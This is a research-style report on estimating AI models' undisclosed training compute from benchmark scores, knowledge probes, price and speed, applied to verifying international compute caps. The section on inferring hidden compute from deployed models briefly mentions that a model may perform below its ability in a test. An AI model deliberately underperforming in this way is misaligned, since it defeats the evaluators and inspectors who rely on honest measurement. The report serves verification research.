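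This computation is very small compared with training. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters that thinks for 50,000 tokens uses 10^16 operations on a question. Sixteen tries at each of 200 questions would take 3.2 × 10^19 operations, about three millionths of a training run of 10^25 FLOP. A developer or tester can therefore raise a score by letting the model think for a hundred times as long, using a tiny fraction of the computation needed to train a better one.

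The amount of training compute that extra computation at answering time can replace varies with the task. Ku cites earlier work in which this extra computation, when well allocated, matched the gain from making a model about ten times larger. With the same amount of training data, the larger model would have taken about ten times the training compute. An outsider who didn't know that one of two equally trained models had used more computation to answer could therefore infer a 10x ratio in their training compute.

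Extra computation at answer time does not always make up for a smaller model. Ku's two small models imitated DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and wrote thinking text in the same format, but they scored 57% and 63% on the long law test, against 98% for R1. Taking the most common of five answers, another way to use extra computation, made no meaningful difference to any of Ku's models, although the strongest ones had little room to improve.

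### How much error the remedies leave

**A common harness** prevents mistakes like the one in the coverage of Astra's launch. ARC Prize uses its Standard harness to compare all providers under the same minimal conditions. But the same conditions can handicap some models more than others, because a model that has learned to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more when the harness deletes it. This lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games by 25 points and Astra's by 36. If a rival's model lost only half as much as Astra, the comparison would be off by 18 points. At the GPQA slope, 18 points corresponds to a 32x difference in training compute, although the slope for a long task is unknown.

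The problem is much smaller on plain questions. The largest excess Epoch AI found in self-reported GPQA Diamond scores corresponds to a compute ratio of 1.7x.

If a tester draws **several prompts** at random from a varied pool, they can calculate the error that remains. With 16 prompts and good marking, that error is equivalent to a difference of about 1.2x in training compute. The calculation covers only wordings like those in the pool, so a format missing from the pool can still favor one model.

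**Score curves over thinking budgets** show how each model scores at several levels of effort. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* connects each model's results in this way, and the curves typically flatten as thinking time grows. If two models both reach a plateau, the tester can compare the plateaus even if one developer's "high" setting allows more thinking than the other's.

If a model's score is still rising at the highest effort setting, some error remains. Astra gained 3.4 points from the last increase in effort on the Standard harness, equivalent to 1.9x more training compute at the GPQA slope. Effort labels are also a poor measure of total computation. On the same harness, Astra's run at maximum effort cost about $26,000, while its run at medium effort cost about $48,000. Even a score that has completely leveled off reflects how well post-training taught the model to use its thinking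 time, as well as how much compute went into training.

**Best effort for both models** means giving each one the harness, tools and thinking time that suit it. ARC Prize now reports scores with both harnesses because they measure different things. The second shows more of what a model can do, but with it Astra scores so close to 100% on ARC-AGI-3 that a better model would have little room to score higher, and the tester would need harder tasks.

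It is also difficult to put equal effort into getting the best score from each model. A government could get the ideal settings for a domestic model from its developer, but would have to guess them for a rival's. GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores puzzled even OpenAI until its staff read through the model's attempts. Working harder on one model can itself create a gap in scores, and in the extreme case a developer may train a model for the test. The method also assumes that nobody has deliberately weakened the rival's product.

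For long tasks, these remedies can still leave an error of tens of points, which is too large for any useful inference about compute. For plain questions, if the tester combines several prompts, careful marking and long thinking budgets, the remaining difference between set-ups might have a standard deviation of only 2 points. That figure is a judgment based on the results above, since none of the experiments combined all the remedies. At GPQA Diamond's slope, a 2-point standard deviation would make 2.9x the smallest ratio attributable to compute, however many questions the tester asked.

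## Can scores reveal compute when developers train their models differently?

When two models come from different developers, part of the gap in their capabilities is due to differences in their training recipes. This holds even if a tester has measured the gap accurately by accounting for question noise, repeated runs and elicitation.

### One score, two unknowns

With C for capability and F for training compute, the relation that Ho and colleagues fitted within model families is

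**C = k × ln(F) + b**

where k averages 0.168 and b is the quality of the recipe. Subtracting one model's equation from another's and solving for the compute ratio gives

**F₁/F₂ = exp((gap in C − gap in b) / k)**

For two models with the same recipe, the gap in b is zero, so the gap in C gives the compute ratio. For models from different developers, the tester can measure only the gap in C. A gap of 0.3 units, or about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, could mean that the stronger model had 6 times the compute and an equally good recipe, or that both had the same compute and the stronger model's recipe was 0.3 units better. The stronger model could also have had a sixth of the compute and a recipe that was 0.6 units better.

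More benchmarks would measure C more precisely, but in this model compute and recipe affect C only through their sum, so the tester needs information about b from a source other than the scores.

### How fast recipes improve

Ho and colleagues calculated b for the leading models with known compute, excluding distilled ones, and found that it rose by 0.297 units a year. Dividing by k and taking the exponential gives 5.9, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold each year. At that rate, a developer whose methods are six months ahead of a rival's will seem to have used 2.4 times as much compute (the square root of 5.9) when both used the same amount.

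A tester who knew about the six-month lead could correct for it, but only roughly. The annual rate is 4x with the Llama 2 slope and 20x with the Llama 3.1 slope, and the confidence intervals for the three Llama families together range from 1x to 50x, so half a year's lead could look like anything from no extra compute to 7 times as much.

Other estimates don't narrow this range much. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three of about 3x to 4x a year, including a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, but questions what such figures measure. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the author's best guess is 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. The highest headline figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

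| Estimate | Fall in compute needed per year | Apparent compute ratio from a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier study led by Ho (pre-training, 2012–2023) | 3x | 1.7x |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | 6x | 2.4x |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10x | 3.2x |
| MIRI, median | 16x | 4.0x |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60x | 7.7x |

MIRI's figures measure catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after a model first reaches it. The author set a series of score thresholds on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each threshold, he picked out the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and fitted a line to their compute over time. The slopes ranged from 2x to 30,000x a year. Leaving out the largest slope, with the same weights for the rest, lowers the weighted average from 57x a year (which the post rounds to 60x) to about 25x,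 so the median of 16x is a better summary.

In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one critic argued that the result depended on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, because their developers had used vast amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The author removed both models and got a weighted average of 44x and the same median, and the critic withdrew the claim. Other objections were harder to answer. Newer models are more likely to have had training aimed at benchmarks, and some reach high scores through longer reasoning at test time rather than more training. The data also omit OpenAI's o1, whose compute is unknown. If o1 reached Grok 3's level first and with less compute, the compute needed to reach that level has fallen less steeply since then. Even so, the critic agreed that 3x was too low for catch-up progress, and predicted that the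 compute needed to reach one of the thresholds would fall about 13x over the following year. The author's overall estimate was 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

For a tester, the catch-up rate is the relevant one when a rival has copied a leader's methods or trained on its outputs. It is less relevant to two leading developers that are each inventing their own methods. The statistical approach behind the 3x estimate assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI reports an objection from researcher Parker Whitfill, who argued that this assumption could make the estimate much too high or too low. The approach also doesn't measure how much two developers differ at the same time, which is what a tester most needs to know.

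A single value of b may not describe even one recipe, because some improvements help more at larger scales. Epoch AI cites experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind most current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to 10^23 FLOP gives a saving of more than 20,000x, though that scale is five orders of magnitude beyond most of the experiments. If this pattern holds more widely, a tester can't measure the difference between two recipes on small models and apply the same correction to large ones.

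### GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI's models show how wrong these corrections can be. The next table gives the compute ratios that a tester would infer from Ho and colleagues' capability scores, assuming equal recipes. The ranges come from using the slopes of the three Llama families.

| Models compared | Gap in C | Inferred compute ratio | Likely actual ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (1.60) and GPT-4.5 (2.09) | 0.49 | 18x (12x–59x) | about 10x |
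| GPT-4.5 (2.09) and GPT-5 (2.65) | 0.56 | 28x (16x–110x) | below 1x |
| GPT-4 (1.60) and o3 (2.51) | 0.91 | 225x (95x–2,000x) | below 3x |
| Grok 4 (2.51) and GPT-5 (2.65) | 0.14 | 2.3x (2.0x–3.2x) | about 0.2x |

The inference works best for GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. According to tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, GPT-4.5 had ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4. On the average slope, that would add 0.39 units, leaving only 0.10 for nearly two years of better methods, whereas the 6x trend would have added almost 0.6. The same post extrapolates from eight Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and finds GPT-4.5 on or above their trend. A slope measured on one developer's models can evidently carry over to another's, at least when most of the improvement comes from pre-training.

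Inferring compute from scores fails for GPT-5, which very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. If the two had used equal amounts, GPT-5's training recipe would have had to be 28 times as efficient to explain its scores. The general trend predicts a gain of only 2.4 times over the roughly six months between their releases.

OpenAI could have applied GPT-5's new post-training methods to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks this would have taken more time and experimental compute than OpenAI could spare with competitors close behind. A tester therefore can't assume that a developer used its best training methods on its largest model.

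The error is even larger for o3. Epoch AI says that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including o3, used less than three times GPT-4's compute. A tester who ignored changes in training methods would have overestimated o3's compute by a factor of at least 75.

Models released at about the same time can also differ widely in training efficiency. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and scored slightly higher with around a fifth of the training compute. Together, the differences in compute and score imply that GPT-5's training recipe was about 11 times as efficient. Correcting for release dates would not have removed this difference.

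A developer's older models are weak evidence of how efficiently its next model will use compute, so a tester can't reliably use them to estimate the developer's advantage and subtract it. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that company-specific effects explained 14–18% of the differences in performance among 809 models released between 2022 and 2025, so developers do have lasting strengths. But the compute efficiency of two models from one company could differ by more than 40x.

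### Training aimed at the test

A developer can also raise scores by training a model on the kind of task that a benchmark contains, such as by including multiple-choice exercises in the training data or choosing the data mixture that gives the best benchmark results. This can be innocent, unlike training on the benchmark's own questions, which is cheating.

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) measured the effect on 56 base models with known training compute. The researchers fitted a line relating scores to the logarithm of compute, with an extra term for models trained after November 2023, when developers' reports began to describe such practices. At equal compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. On a benchmark where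 scores rise 20 points for each tenfold increase in compute, those leads would look like 2.2 and 8.9 times as much compute.

The team then gave every model the same extra training on similar tasks, using about 100,000 multiple-choice examples for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant.

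The extra training took very little compute. It consisted of three passes over 30 million tokens for MMLU and three over 200 million for GSM8K. For a model already trained on 2 trillion tokens, such as Llama 2-70B, that adds 0.0045% and 0.03% to its training compute, respectively.

Two further experiments support the explanation. In the first, the team gave this training to only some of the older models, which gained a lead much like that of the newer models. In the second, the team changed the format of ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. Newer models had no apparent advantage in the usual format, where the tester checks which answer the model rates as the most probable continuation, but an advantage appeared when the same questions were presented as multiple choice with lettered options. Memorization would be a poor explanation for this difference, since the questions hadn't changed.

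A tester can use the same remedy before comparing two models, but needs permission to train both, which a rival is unlikely to give for its deployed product. The tester also needs enough suitable training data, which may not exist for newer and harder tasks. If a developer used a large private collection of such data, the tester may be unable to match it.

After the correction, the newer base models in this study were only modestly better than older ones at the same compute, so some of the progress described above may come from better preparation for tests rather than better methods. However, most of these models predate reasoning training. Ho and colleagues looked for a similar effect by comparing benchmarks on which a major developer had published a score with benchmarks on which none had. Models did 0.12 units better on the first group. The difference was not statistically significant,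 but if real, it is equivalent to doubling the training compute.

### Learning from another model

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually larger model, the teacher. In the simplest version, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's answers to many questions. The student may also learn the probabilities that the teacher gave to each possible next token, which carry more information than the chosen token alone. In both cases, the student's training examples are cleaner and more useful than ordinary web text, so it needs less training to reach a given level of capability.

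Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. A tester who compared only their scores would have judged their compute nearly equal, though the teacher had used more than 30 times as much.

Whether that is an error depends on whether the teacher's compute counts toward the student's total. Most estimates leave it out, which makes distillation look like a large improvement in methods. But Epoch AI says in its notes on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash that the model implicitly includes the compute of its teacher, Gemini 1.5 Pro. The August 2024 version of Flash scored 50% on GPQA Diamond, while the February version of Pro scored 45%.

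Outsiders often can't tell which models developers have distilled. Ho and colleagues think that o3 may have learned partly from GPT-4.5, which would make its low compute less impressive. Large models can also learn from smaller ones. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* describes training that model partly on data derived from smaller models. Distillation has a limit, because a student generally needs a capable teacher. If a model trained with little compute reaches a new level of capability, someone may already have used the compute to train its teacher.

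### Epoch AI's estimates for undisclosed models

Despite these problems, researchers sometimes estimate compute from scores. In January 2025, Epoch AI did so for 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when it compared the growth of training compute in China and elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes the procedure.

1. Collect benchmark scores for many models whose training compute is known.
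2. For each benchmark, fit an S-curve relating score to compute.
3. Find the point on each curve that matches the undisclosed model's score, and read off the compute.
4. Combine the results from the different benchmarks, and check that they stay reasonable when some scores are left out.
5. Adjust the estimate for anything else known about the developer's computing resources.

The estimate depends heavily on the models chosen in the first step. GPT-4o scored 49% on GPQA Diamond. If scores rise 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, starting from Llama 3.1-405B (51% with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP) gives an estimate of 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o. Starting from GPT-4 (33% with 2.1 × 10^25) gives 4.5 × 10^26, and starting from DeepSeek-V2 (42% with 1.0 × 10^24) gives 3.8 × 10^24. The highest estimate is nearly 120 times the lowest.

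To limit this problem, Epoch AI fitted its curves only to models about as efficient as the Llama 3 family or better. This is sensible for leading models of 2024, but it in effect assumes a value for b. If a developer had an unusually good training method, the procedure would overestimate the developer's compute.

Epoch AI calls the 11 estimates more speculative than most of its others and left them out of its main dataset. It also warns researchers not to use such figures to study how scores depend on compute, because the reasoning would be circular. Adding them did not noticeably change its conclusions about China, but that is weak evidence for any single estimate, because the trend lines were based on 109 models and errors in a few of them could largely average out. Errors would not average out this way if a government relied on one estimate to accuse a developer of exceeding a limit.

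### How widely models scatter

Scatter measures the recipe error as the standard deviation of the compute estimate, in orders of magnitude. A scatter of 0.3 means that estimates are typically off by a factor of 2, and 0.5 means a factor of about 3.

Epoch AI's GPQA Diamond data allow a rough measurement of how far scores scatter around the compute trend. The sample is seven models trained with at least 10^24 FLOP and released between April and July 2024, close enough together that general progress should matter little. They are DeepSeek-V2, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, GLM-4, Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3-70B and the two larger Llama 3.1 models. The sample leaves out other models in the data from those months, such as Nemotron-4 340B. Around a line with a slope of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, the seven scores have a standard deviation of 7.0 points, which is equivalent to 0.58 orders of magnitude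 of compute.

Some of this scatter comes from other errors. Removing question and answer noise, at about 2.7 points per model, reduces the scatter to 0.54. The compute estimate for GLM-4 could be wrong by a factor of ten, and leaving that model out before removing the noise gives 0.50. But the seven models come from only four developers, and models from the same developer often share much of their training recipe, so the true scatter between developers could be larger.

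To turn scatter into a smallest detectable ratio, suppose that the tester wants to know only whether a model had more compute than its developer declared. A surprisingly low score would not count as evidence, so the test is one-sided. With 5% false alarms and 80% power, the multiplier is 1.64 + 0.84, or about 2.49, instead of 2.8:

**smallest detectable ratio = 10^(2.49 × scatter)**

The first column of ratios below is for comparing one model with a well-established trend. Comparing two models directly multiplies the scatter by √2, because both training recipes are uncertain.

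| Scatter per model (orders of magnitude) | One model against a trend | Two models from different developers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8x | 2.2x |
| 0.3 | 5.6x | 11x |
| 0.5 | 18x | 57x |
| 0.7 | 55x | 290x |

A scatter of 0.3 would be very good. It would roughly match the accuracy of the compute figures that Epoch AI labels "Confident", which have a 90% interval of 3x either way and usually rest on disclosed training details. The measured scatter is closer to 0.5, so a tester would reliably detect only an excess of 18-fold or more over the declared compute. For plain question tests, this scatter is a much larger error than those from question noise, repeated training or careful elicitation.

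The scatter estimate of 0.5 is uncertain. With seven models, its 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to over 1, even if we treat the models as independent. Even at 0.4, the smallest detectable excess is 10x. Combining many benchmarks should remove some of the scatter that comes from a model's strength in one subject, but it would not remove a general advantage such as GPT-5's over Grok 4.

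## What do a model's factual knowledge, price and speed reveal about its size?

Benchmark scores are a poor guide to training compute, largely because a better training recipe can raise them without extra compute. A tester could avoid much of this error by measuring something that recipes affect less, such as the number of parameters (N in the rule C ≈ 6ND). Developers of closed models rarely disclose this number, but outsiders can estimate it from a model's factual knowledge, price and speed.

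### Why facts take up space

A skill such as long division takes little storage, because one method solves every problem. But a model has to store the founding year of a small museum, because it can't work the year out from anything else. If the model can narrow the date to 500 possible years, storing the exact year takes another log2(500), or about 9, bits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites experiments that put the capacity of language models at roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, a model would need at least 4.5 billion parameters to store a billion such dates.

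Li argues that better recipes can shrink the space a model needs for reasoning and grammar, but not the space it needs for facts. A model's factual knowledge therefore sets a minimum on its size. To estimate the size itself, a tester must also assume that different developers' models were trained on similar facts and filled a similar share of their capacity. Most of the method's problems come from that assumption.

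### How the knowledge probes work

Li, chief scientist of the AI assistant company Pine AI, published the probes in April 2026 and later revised them. The description below is of the revised version.

1. Collect 1,400 factual questions. GPT-5 wrote 401, mostly easy ones, since it can't ask about facts it doesn't know. Another 557 come from Wikidata, a public database, and 345 ask about computer scientists. The other 97 are mostly handwritten.
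2. Sort the questions into seven tiers of 200, using six "landmark" models of increasing size. A question belongs to the tier of the first landmark that answers it correctly.
3. Put the questions to each model and have another model mark the answers. Refusals and wrong answers both score zero. The final score is the average over the seven tiers.
4. Fit a line relating this score to size for 93 open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights and therefore the size.
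5. Use the line to convert a closed model's score into a size.

| Tier | Landmark model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Capital of Norway |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | Founding year of Hunan Normal University |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | Research field of the computer scientist Peter Druschel |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) | Founding year of Eliot, Maine |
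| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (undisclosed) | Founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia |
| 7 | None | Country in which Tadekho Hill lies |

With N in billions of parameters, the fitted line is

**accuracy = 0.159 × log10(N) + 0.242**

GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which corresponds to about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 15 trillion. Subtracting 0.242 from 0.826 and dividing by 0.159 gives 3.67, the base-10 logarithm of the parameter count in billions.

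The line explains 91% of the variation in scores among the open models, which have 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Li also left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others. The median error was 1.48x, 72% of predictions were within 2x, and the 90% interval extended 3.2x in either direction. Question noise accounts for little of this error. Li removed 89 ambiguous or faulty questions, and the remaining 1,311 keep the standard error of a score below about 1.4 points, or 1.2x in size. Most of the remaining error comes from differences between models, so a longer test would not reduce it much.

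Newer training recipes barely change the relationship between factual accuracy and model size, which is the most useful result for a tester. Among 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, factual accuracy at a fixed size rose by 0.13 points a month (95% interval −0.04 to 0.33). By contrast, GPQA Diamond scores at a fixed size rose by about 2 points a month. The factual probes may still drift somewhat, and a year of drift at the upper end of the interval would make a new model look about 1.8 times as large as an old one of the same size.

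### Refusals, experts and missing facts

A refusal scores the same as not knowing the answer, and some developers train their models to refuse when unsure. In the fifth tier, Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15%. Overall, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, a gap that would correspond to a 22-fold difference in size. Li attributes most of the gap to refusals.

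Penalizing wrong answers favors cautious models over those that guess. With no penalty, the estimated size is 2.2 trillion parameters for GPT-4.1 and 538 billion for Claude Opus 4.7. With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, both estimates are 1.2 trillion, and with a penalty of two points, the estimate for Opus is slightly larger. The line fits the open models about equally well in all three cases, so the fit doesn't show which score is right.

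Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which divide much of their network into blocks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. Their active parameters are therefore a small part of the total. Among 41 such models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in knowledge, and active parameters explained 41%. Estimates for individual models can be far off. The fitted line predicts 1.5 trillion parameters for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion, and 18 billion for Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion. A tester would infer that V4 Flash was more than 80 times the size of Scout, when the real ratio is 2.6.

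Training data also affect how large a model looks. Computer scientists account for 43% of the questions in the three hardest tiers, so a model trained on more computer science papers will probably look larger. A developer might also leave obscure facts out of the training data because they have little commercial value.

Li left open models out of the calibration if they refused too often or had lost knowledge in post-training. A closed model could have the same problems, and an outsider wouldn't know to exclude it, so 3.2x is probably too narrow an interval for closed models. At the top of the range, the line is fitted to models of only two sizes, 1 trillion and 1.6 trillion parameters, and GPT-5.5's estimated size is larger than both.

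### An independent check

Li, the only author, says he used AI agents to produce the paper, code and website in about four days, without outside review. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026) reran the first version and found two serious problems.

In that version a wrong answer lost a point, so small models, which guess a lot, could score below zero on the hard tiers. According to the paper, these scores stayed negative, but the code set them to zero. This raised the small models' scores and flattened the line, which made a high score imply a much larger model. The two critics also flagged 131 questions, including a quarter of those about researchers, as ambiguous or wrong.

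Correcting both problems cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion and widened the 90% interval from 3.0x to 5.7x. Sturb and LawrenceC treat the 1.5 trillion figure as evidence that the estimates depend heavily on choices of method, not as the right answer. The finding of no drift over time held in every check they made.

Li replied that the method could not yet reliably estimate the sizes of closed models. His revision removes the penalty for wrong answers, so the treatment of negative scores no longer matters. But removing the penalty has not made the estimate for GPT-5.5 stable. It was 7.6 trillion parameters in his reply, which also used no penalty, and is 4.7 trillion in the revision.

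The questions are also no longer secret. AIMS's *IKP*, an entry in a Stanford collection of AI tests, lists the responses to individual questions as released. If each answer took 9 bits, a model could store all 1,400 in about 6,300 parameters, so a developer could easily make a small model look very large. Testers would need new questions for each test.

### Testing memory of famous texts

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) tries to get around differences in training data by using texts that appear many times in almost every developer's data. Nikolić prompts a model with fragments of 4 to 24 words from 37 works, including *Hamlet* and the US Constitution, and asks for the next word. Nikolić then summarizes the 444 resulting measurements as one number and relates it to the model's size.

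Among 19 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, this number explained 95% of the variation in size (on a logarithmic scale), and every held-out prediction was within a factor of two of the actual size. A separate test compared pairs of models to identify the larger one. About 90% of the differences it identified were correct, and it found 87% of the real differences.

Mixtures of experts are again much harder to size. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro has a trillion parameters, but the method's estimate was 198 billion. Nikolić therefore claims only a minimum size for closed models. On 16 open mixtures of experts, the minimums were all valid, but they ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size.

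The two methods disagree about closed models. Before the reduction to a minimum, Nikolić's estimate from famous texts puts GPT-4.1 at 122 billion parameters, one eighteenth of Li's estimate. The famous-text estimate for MiMo-V2-Pro was five times too low, but even multiplying the GPT-4.1 figure by five would leave it just below Li's 90% interval. The methods also disagree about whether Claude Haiku grew or shrank. From Claude 3.5 Haiku to Claude Haiku 4.5, the estimated size falls by nearly two thirds on Li's line, probably because of more frequent refusals, and nearly doubles on Nikolić's.

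### Price and speed

Chips have to read every active parameter from memory to write a token, so a model's speed puts a rough ceiling on its number of active parameters. Suppose a provider's chips can together read 25 trillion bytes a second, and the model writes 100 tokens a second. The chips can read at most 250 billion bytes per token, which is 250 billion active parameters at one byte each. If the provider compresses each parameter to half a byte, the ceiling is 500 billion. An outsider usually knows neither the hardware nor the compression. Some providers also use a small helper model to draft several tokens at once, which can make the main model faster than this calculation allows.

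An outsider can estimate a model's size from its price in a similar way, because a larger model needs more chip time per token. But the outsider also has to guess the profit margin, and a developer that sells at a loss will seem to have a smaller model than it does. Li puts the error of estimates from price and speed at 2x or more. In published work, researchers have also recovered some architectural details, such as the width of a model's layers, through public interfaces.

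### From parameters to compute

The formula C ≈ 6ND estimates training compute from a model's parameters (N) and training tokens (D). For N, Epoch AI counts only the active experts in a mixture-of-experts model, because the others do no arithmetic for a given token. Factual knowledge follows total parameters more closely, so a knowledge probe can rank two models' training compute in the wrong order. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 has 300 billion parameters, of which 47 billion are active, while one Qwen3.5 model has 397 billion, of which 17 billion are active. If both were trained on the same number of tokens, the Qwen model would have used 2.8 times less compute despite being larger. Price and speed depend more on active parameters, so they usefully complement knowledge probes.

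For dense models, the probe's error leads to a smallest detectable ratio in four steps.

1. Rounded to 3x either way, the 90% interval covers 1.64 standard deviations on each side. One standard deviation is therefore log10(3)/1.64, or 0.29 orders of magnitude.
2. The one-sided test from the previous section has a multiplier of 2.49. The smallest detectable ratio in parameters is 10^(2.49 × 0.29), or about 5.3x.
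3. If an inspector has verified the number of training tokens, compute is proportional to parameters, so the ratio in compute is also 5.3x.
4. If the developer increases tokens in proportion to parameters, roughly as the loss law recommends, compute grows with the square of size. The ratio is then about 28x.

With the unrounded interval of 3.2x, the last two figures become 5.8x and 34x. The table shows how much depends on the interval.

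| 90% interval for size, either way | Detectable ratio in parameters, or in compute with verified tokens | Detectable ratio in compute if tokens grow with size |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 2.9x | 8x |
| 3x | 5.3x | 28x |
| 5.7x (after the critics' corrections) | 14x | 190x |

The top row is optimistic for price and speed because 2x is the smallest error Li attributes to them, not a tested 90% interval. Benchmark scores could reliably reveal an excess of about 18x. A knowledge probe with a 3x interval could reveal a smaller excess than that if the token count is verified, but only a larger one if it isn't.

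### Compute that adds no parameters

A developer can also use much more compute without making the model larger, by training it on more tokens. Llama 3-8B had about 110 times as many training tokens per parameter as the loss law recommended at 10^25 FLOP, so it took about 110 times the compute of a model of the same size trained at the recommended ratio. A state could hide a large compute surplus this way, and an accurate estimate of the model's size would not reveal it.

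Longer training may still affect how many facts a model knows, because repeated exposure helps it store rare ones. Once the model's capacity is full, further training should add few. Llama 3.1-70B was trained on more than 200 tokens per parameter, and Li's line puts it at about four times its real size, possibly in part because of that long training. But the score alone can't distinguish a small model with long training from a larger one with less.

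Reinforcement learning probably leaves even less trace in a model's factual knowledge, because it teaches the model to use what it knows but supplies few new facts. DeepSeek-R1 was built from DeepSeek-V3, and both have 671 billion parameters. The first version of Li's probes estimated that V3 was 1.4 times as large as R1, but after Sturb and LawrenceC's corrections, the estimate for R1 was 1.3 times as large as the one for V3. Spending as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training would double total compute without changing the number of parameters.

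## Could a rival infer hidden training compute from a deployed model?

Suppose two states have agreed to cap training compute, and one tests the other's public models for signs of a covert surplus, which is training compute beyond what the other declared or the agreement allowed.

A deployed model gives a rival a lower bound on what its developer can do. If a state declares only small training runs but releases a model much stronger than such runs usually produce, it either used more compute than it declared or has an unusually good training recipe. Recipes differ so much between developers that a surprisingly strong model is only weak evidence of undeclared compute.

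An ordinary deployed model is even weaker evidence that there is no surplus compute. The developer may have a stronger model that it doesn't deploy, perhaps because it has a military use or costs too much to run for the public. A model may also perform below its ability in a test. And a state may use its surplus compute for experiments that improve later models rather than the deployed one.

### How much one alarm should count

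In the first section's example, five of 100 models had a covert surplus. A test with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate flagged four of them, along with an average of 4.75 of the 95 others. The probability that a flagged model has a covert surplus is therefore 4 / 8.75, or about 46%. If the test doesn't flag a model, the probability falls from 5% to about 1%.

The same calculation is easier to extend in odds:

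**odds after an alarm = odds before × (chance of an alarm if cheating / chance of an alarm if honest)**

A 5% probability equals odds of 1 to 19. The ratio in brackets is 80/5, or 16, so an alarm changes the odds to 16 to 19, which is again a probability of 46%.

The 80% figure is generous. If recipes scatter by 0.5 orders of magnitude, as measured earlier, a test of one model against a trend has 80% power only when the surplus is about 18x. The table shows the results for smaller surpluses, with the false-alarm rate held at 5%.

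| Size of the covert surplus | Chance of an alarm | Probability of cheating after an alarm | Probability after no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 15% | 14% | 4.5% |
| 4x | 33% | 26% | 3.6% |
| 10x | 64% | 40% | 2.0% |
| 18x | 80% | 46% | 1.1% |

Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 would be in the 4x row. A test would miss it two times out of three, and a result showing no violation would barely change the inspector's opinion.

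All four rows also assume that the cheating state deploys the model it trained illegally. If only half of cheating states did so and the rest deployed a legal one, the chance of detecting an 18x surplus would fall from 80% to about 43%. An alarm would then raise the estimated probability that the state had cheated to 31%, and a clean result would lower it only to 3%.

### Adding a second source

Suppose an inspector puts the probability of cheating at 46%, and then a second source, such as power readings from a data center, flags the state. This source also catches 80% of cheats and wrongly flags 5% of honest states. If its errors are independent of the test's, the inspector multiplies the odds by 16 again, which brings them to 256 to 19, a probability of 93%. A less accurate source, which catches half of the cheats and wrongly flags 10% of honest states, would still raise the probability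 to 81%. If the better source doesn't flag the state, the probability drops to 15%.

A second set of benchmarks would add much less, because a developer with an excellent recipe will probably do well on those too. If the second set flags 80% of the honest developers and 95% of the cheats that the first set flagged, a second flag multiplies the odds of cheating by only 1.19, raising the probability from 46% to 50%. The inspector gains far more from a mediocre source with unrelated errors than from another good test with the same weakness.

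### The dispute over DeepSeek-V3

In January 2025, people argued about whether the Chinese company DeepSeek had more compute than it admitted. DeepSeek had released its V3 model the month before. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that the full training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips. Pre-training took 2.664 million of those hours, or less than two months on a cluster of 2,048 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the training cost $5.576 million, excluding earlier research and trial runs.

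These numbers were surprisingly low. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that Meta had used 30.84 million GPU-hours on a better chip, the H100, to train Llama 3.1-405B, which performed about as well as V3 or worse. That is 11 times as many GPU-hours as V3 took. In January DeepSeek released R1, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%.

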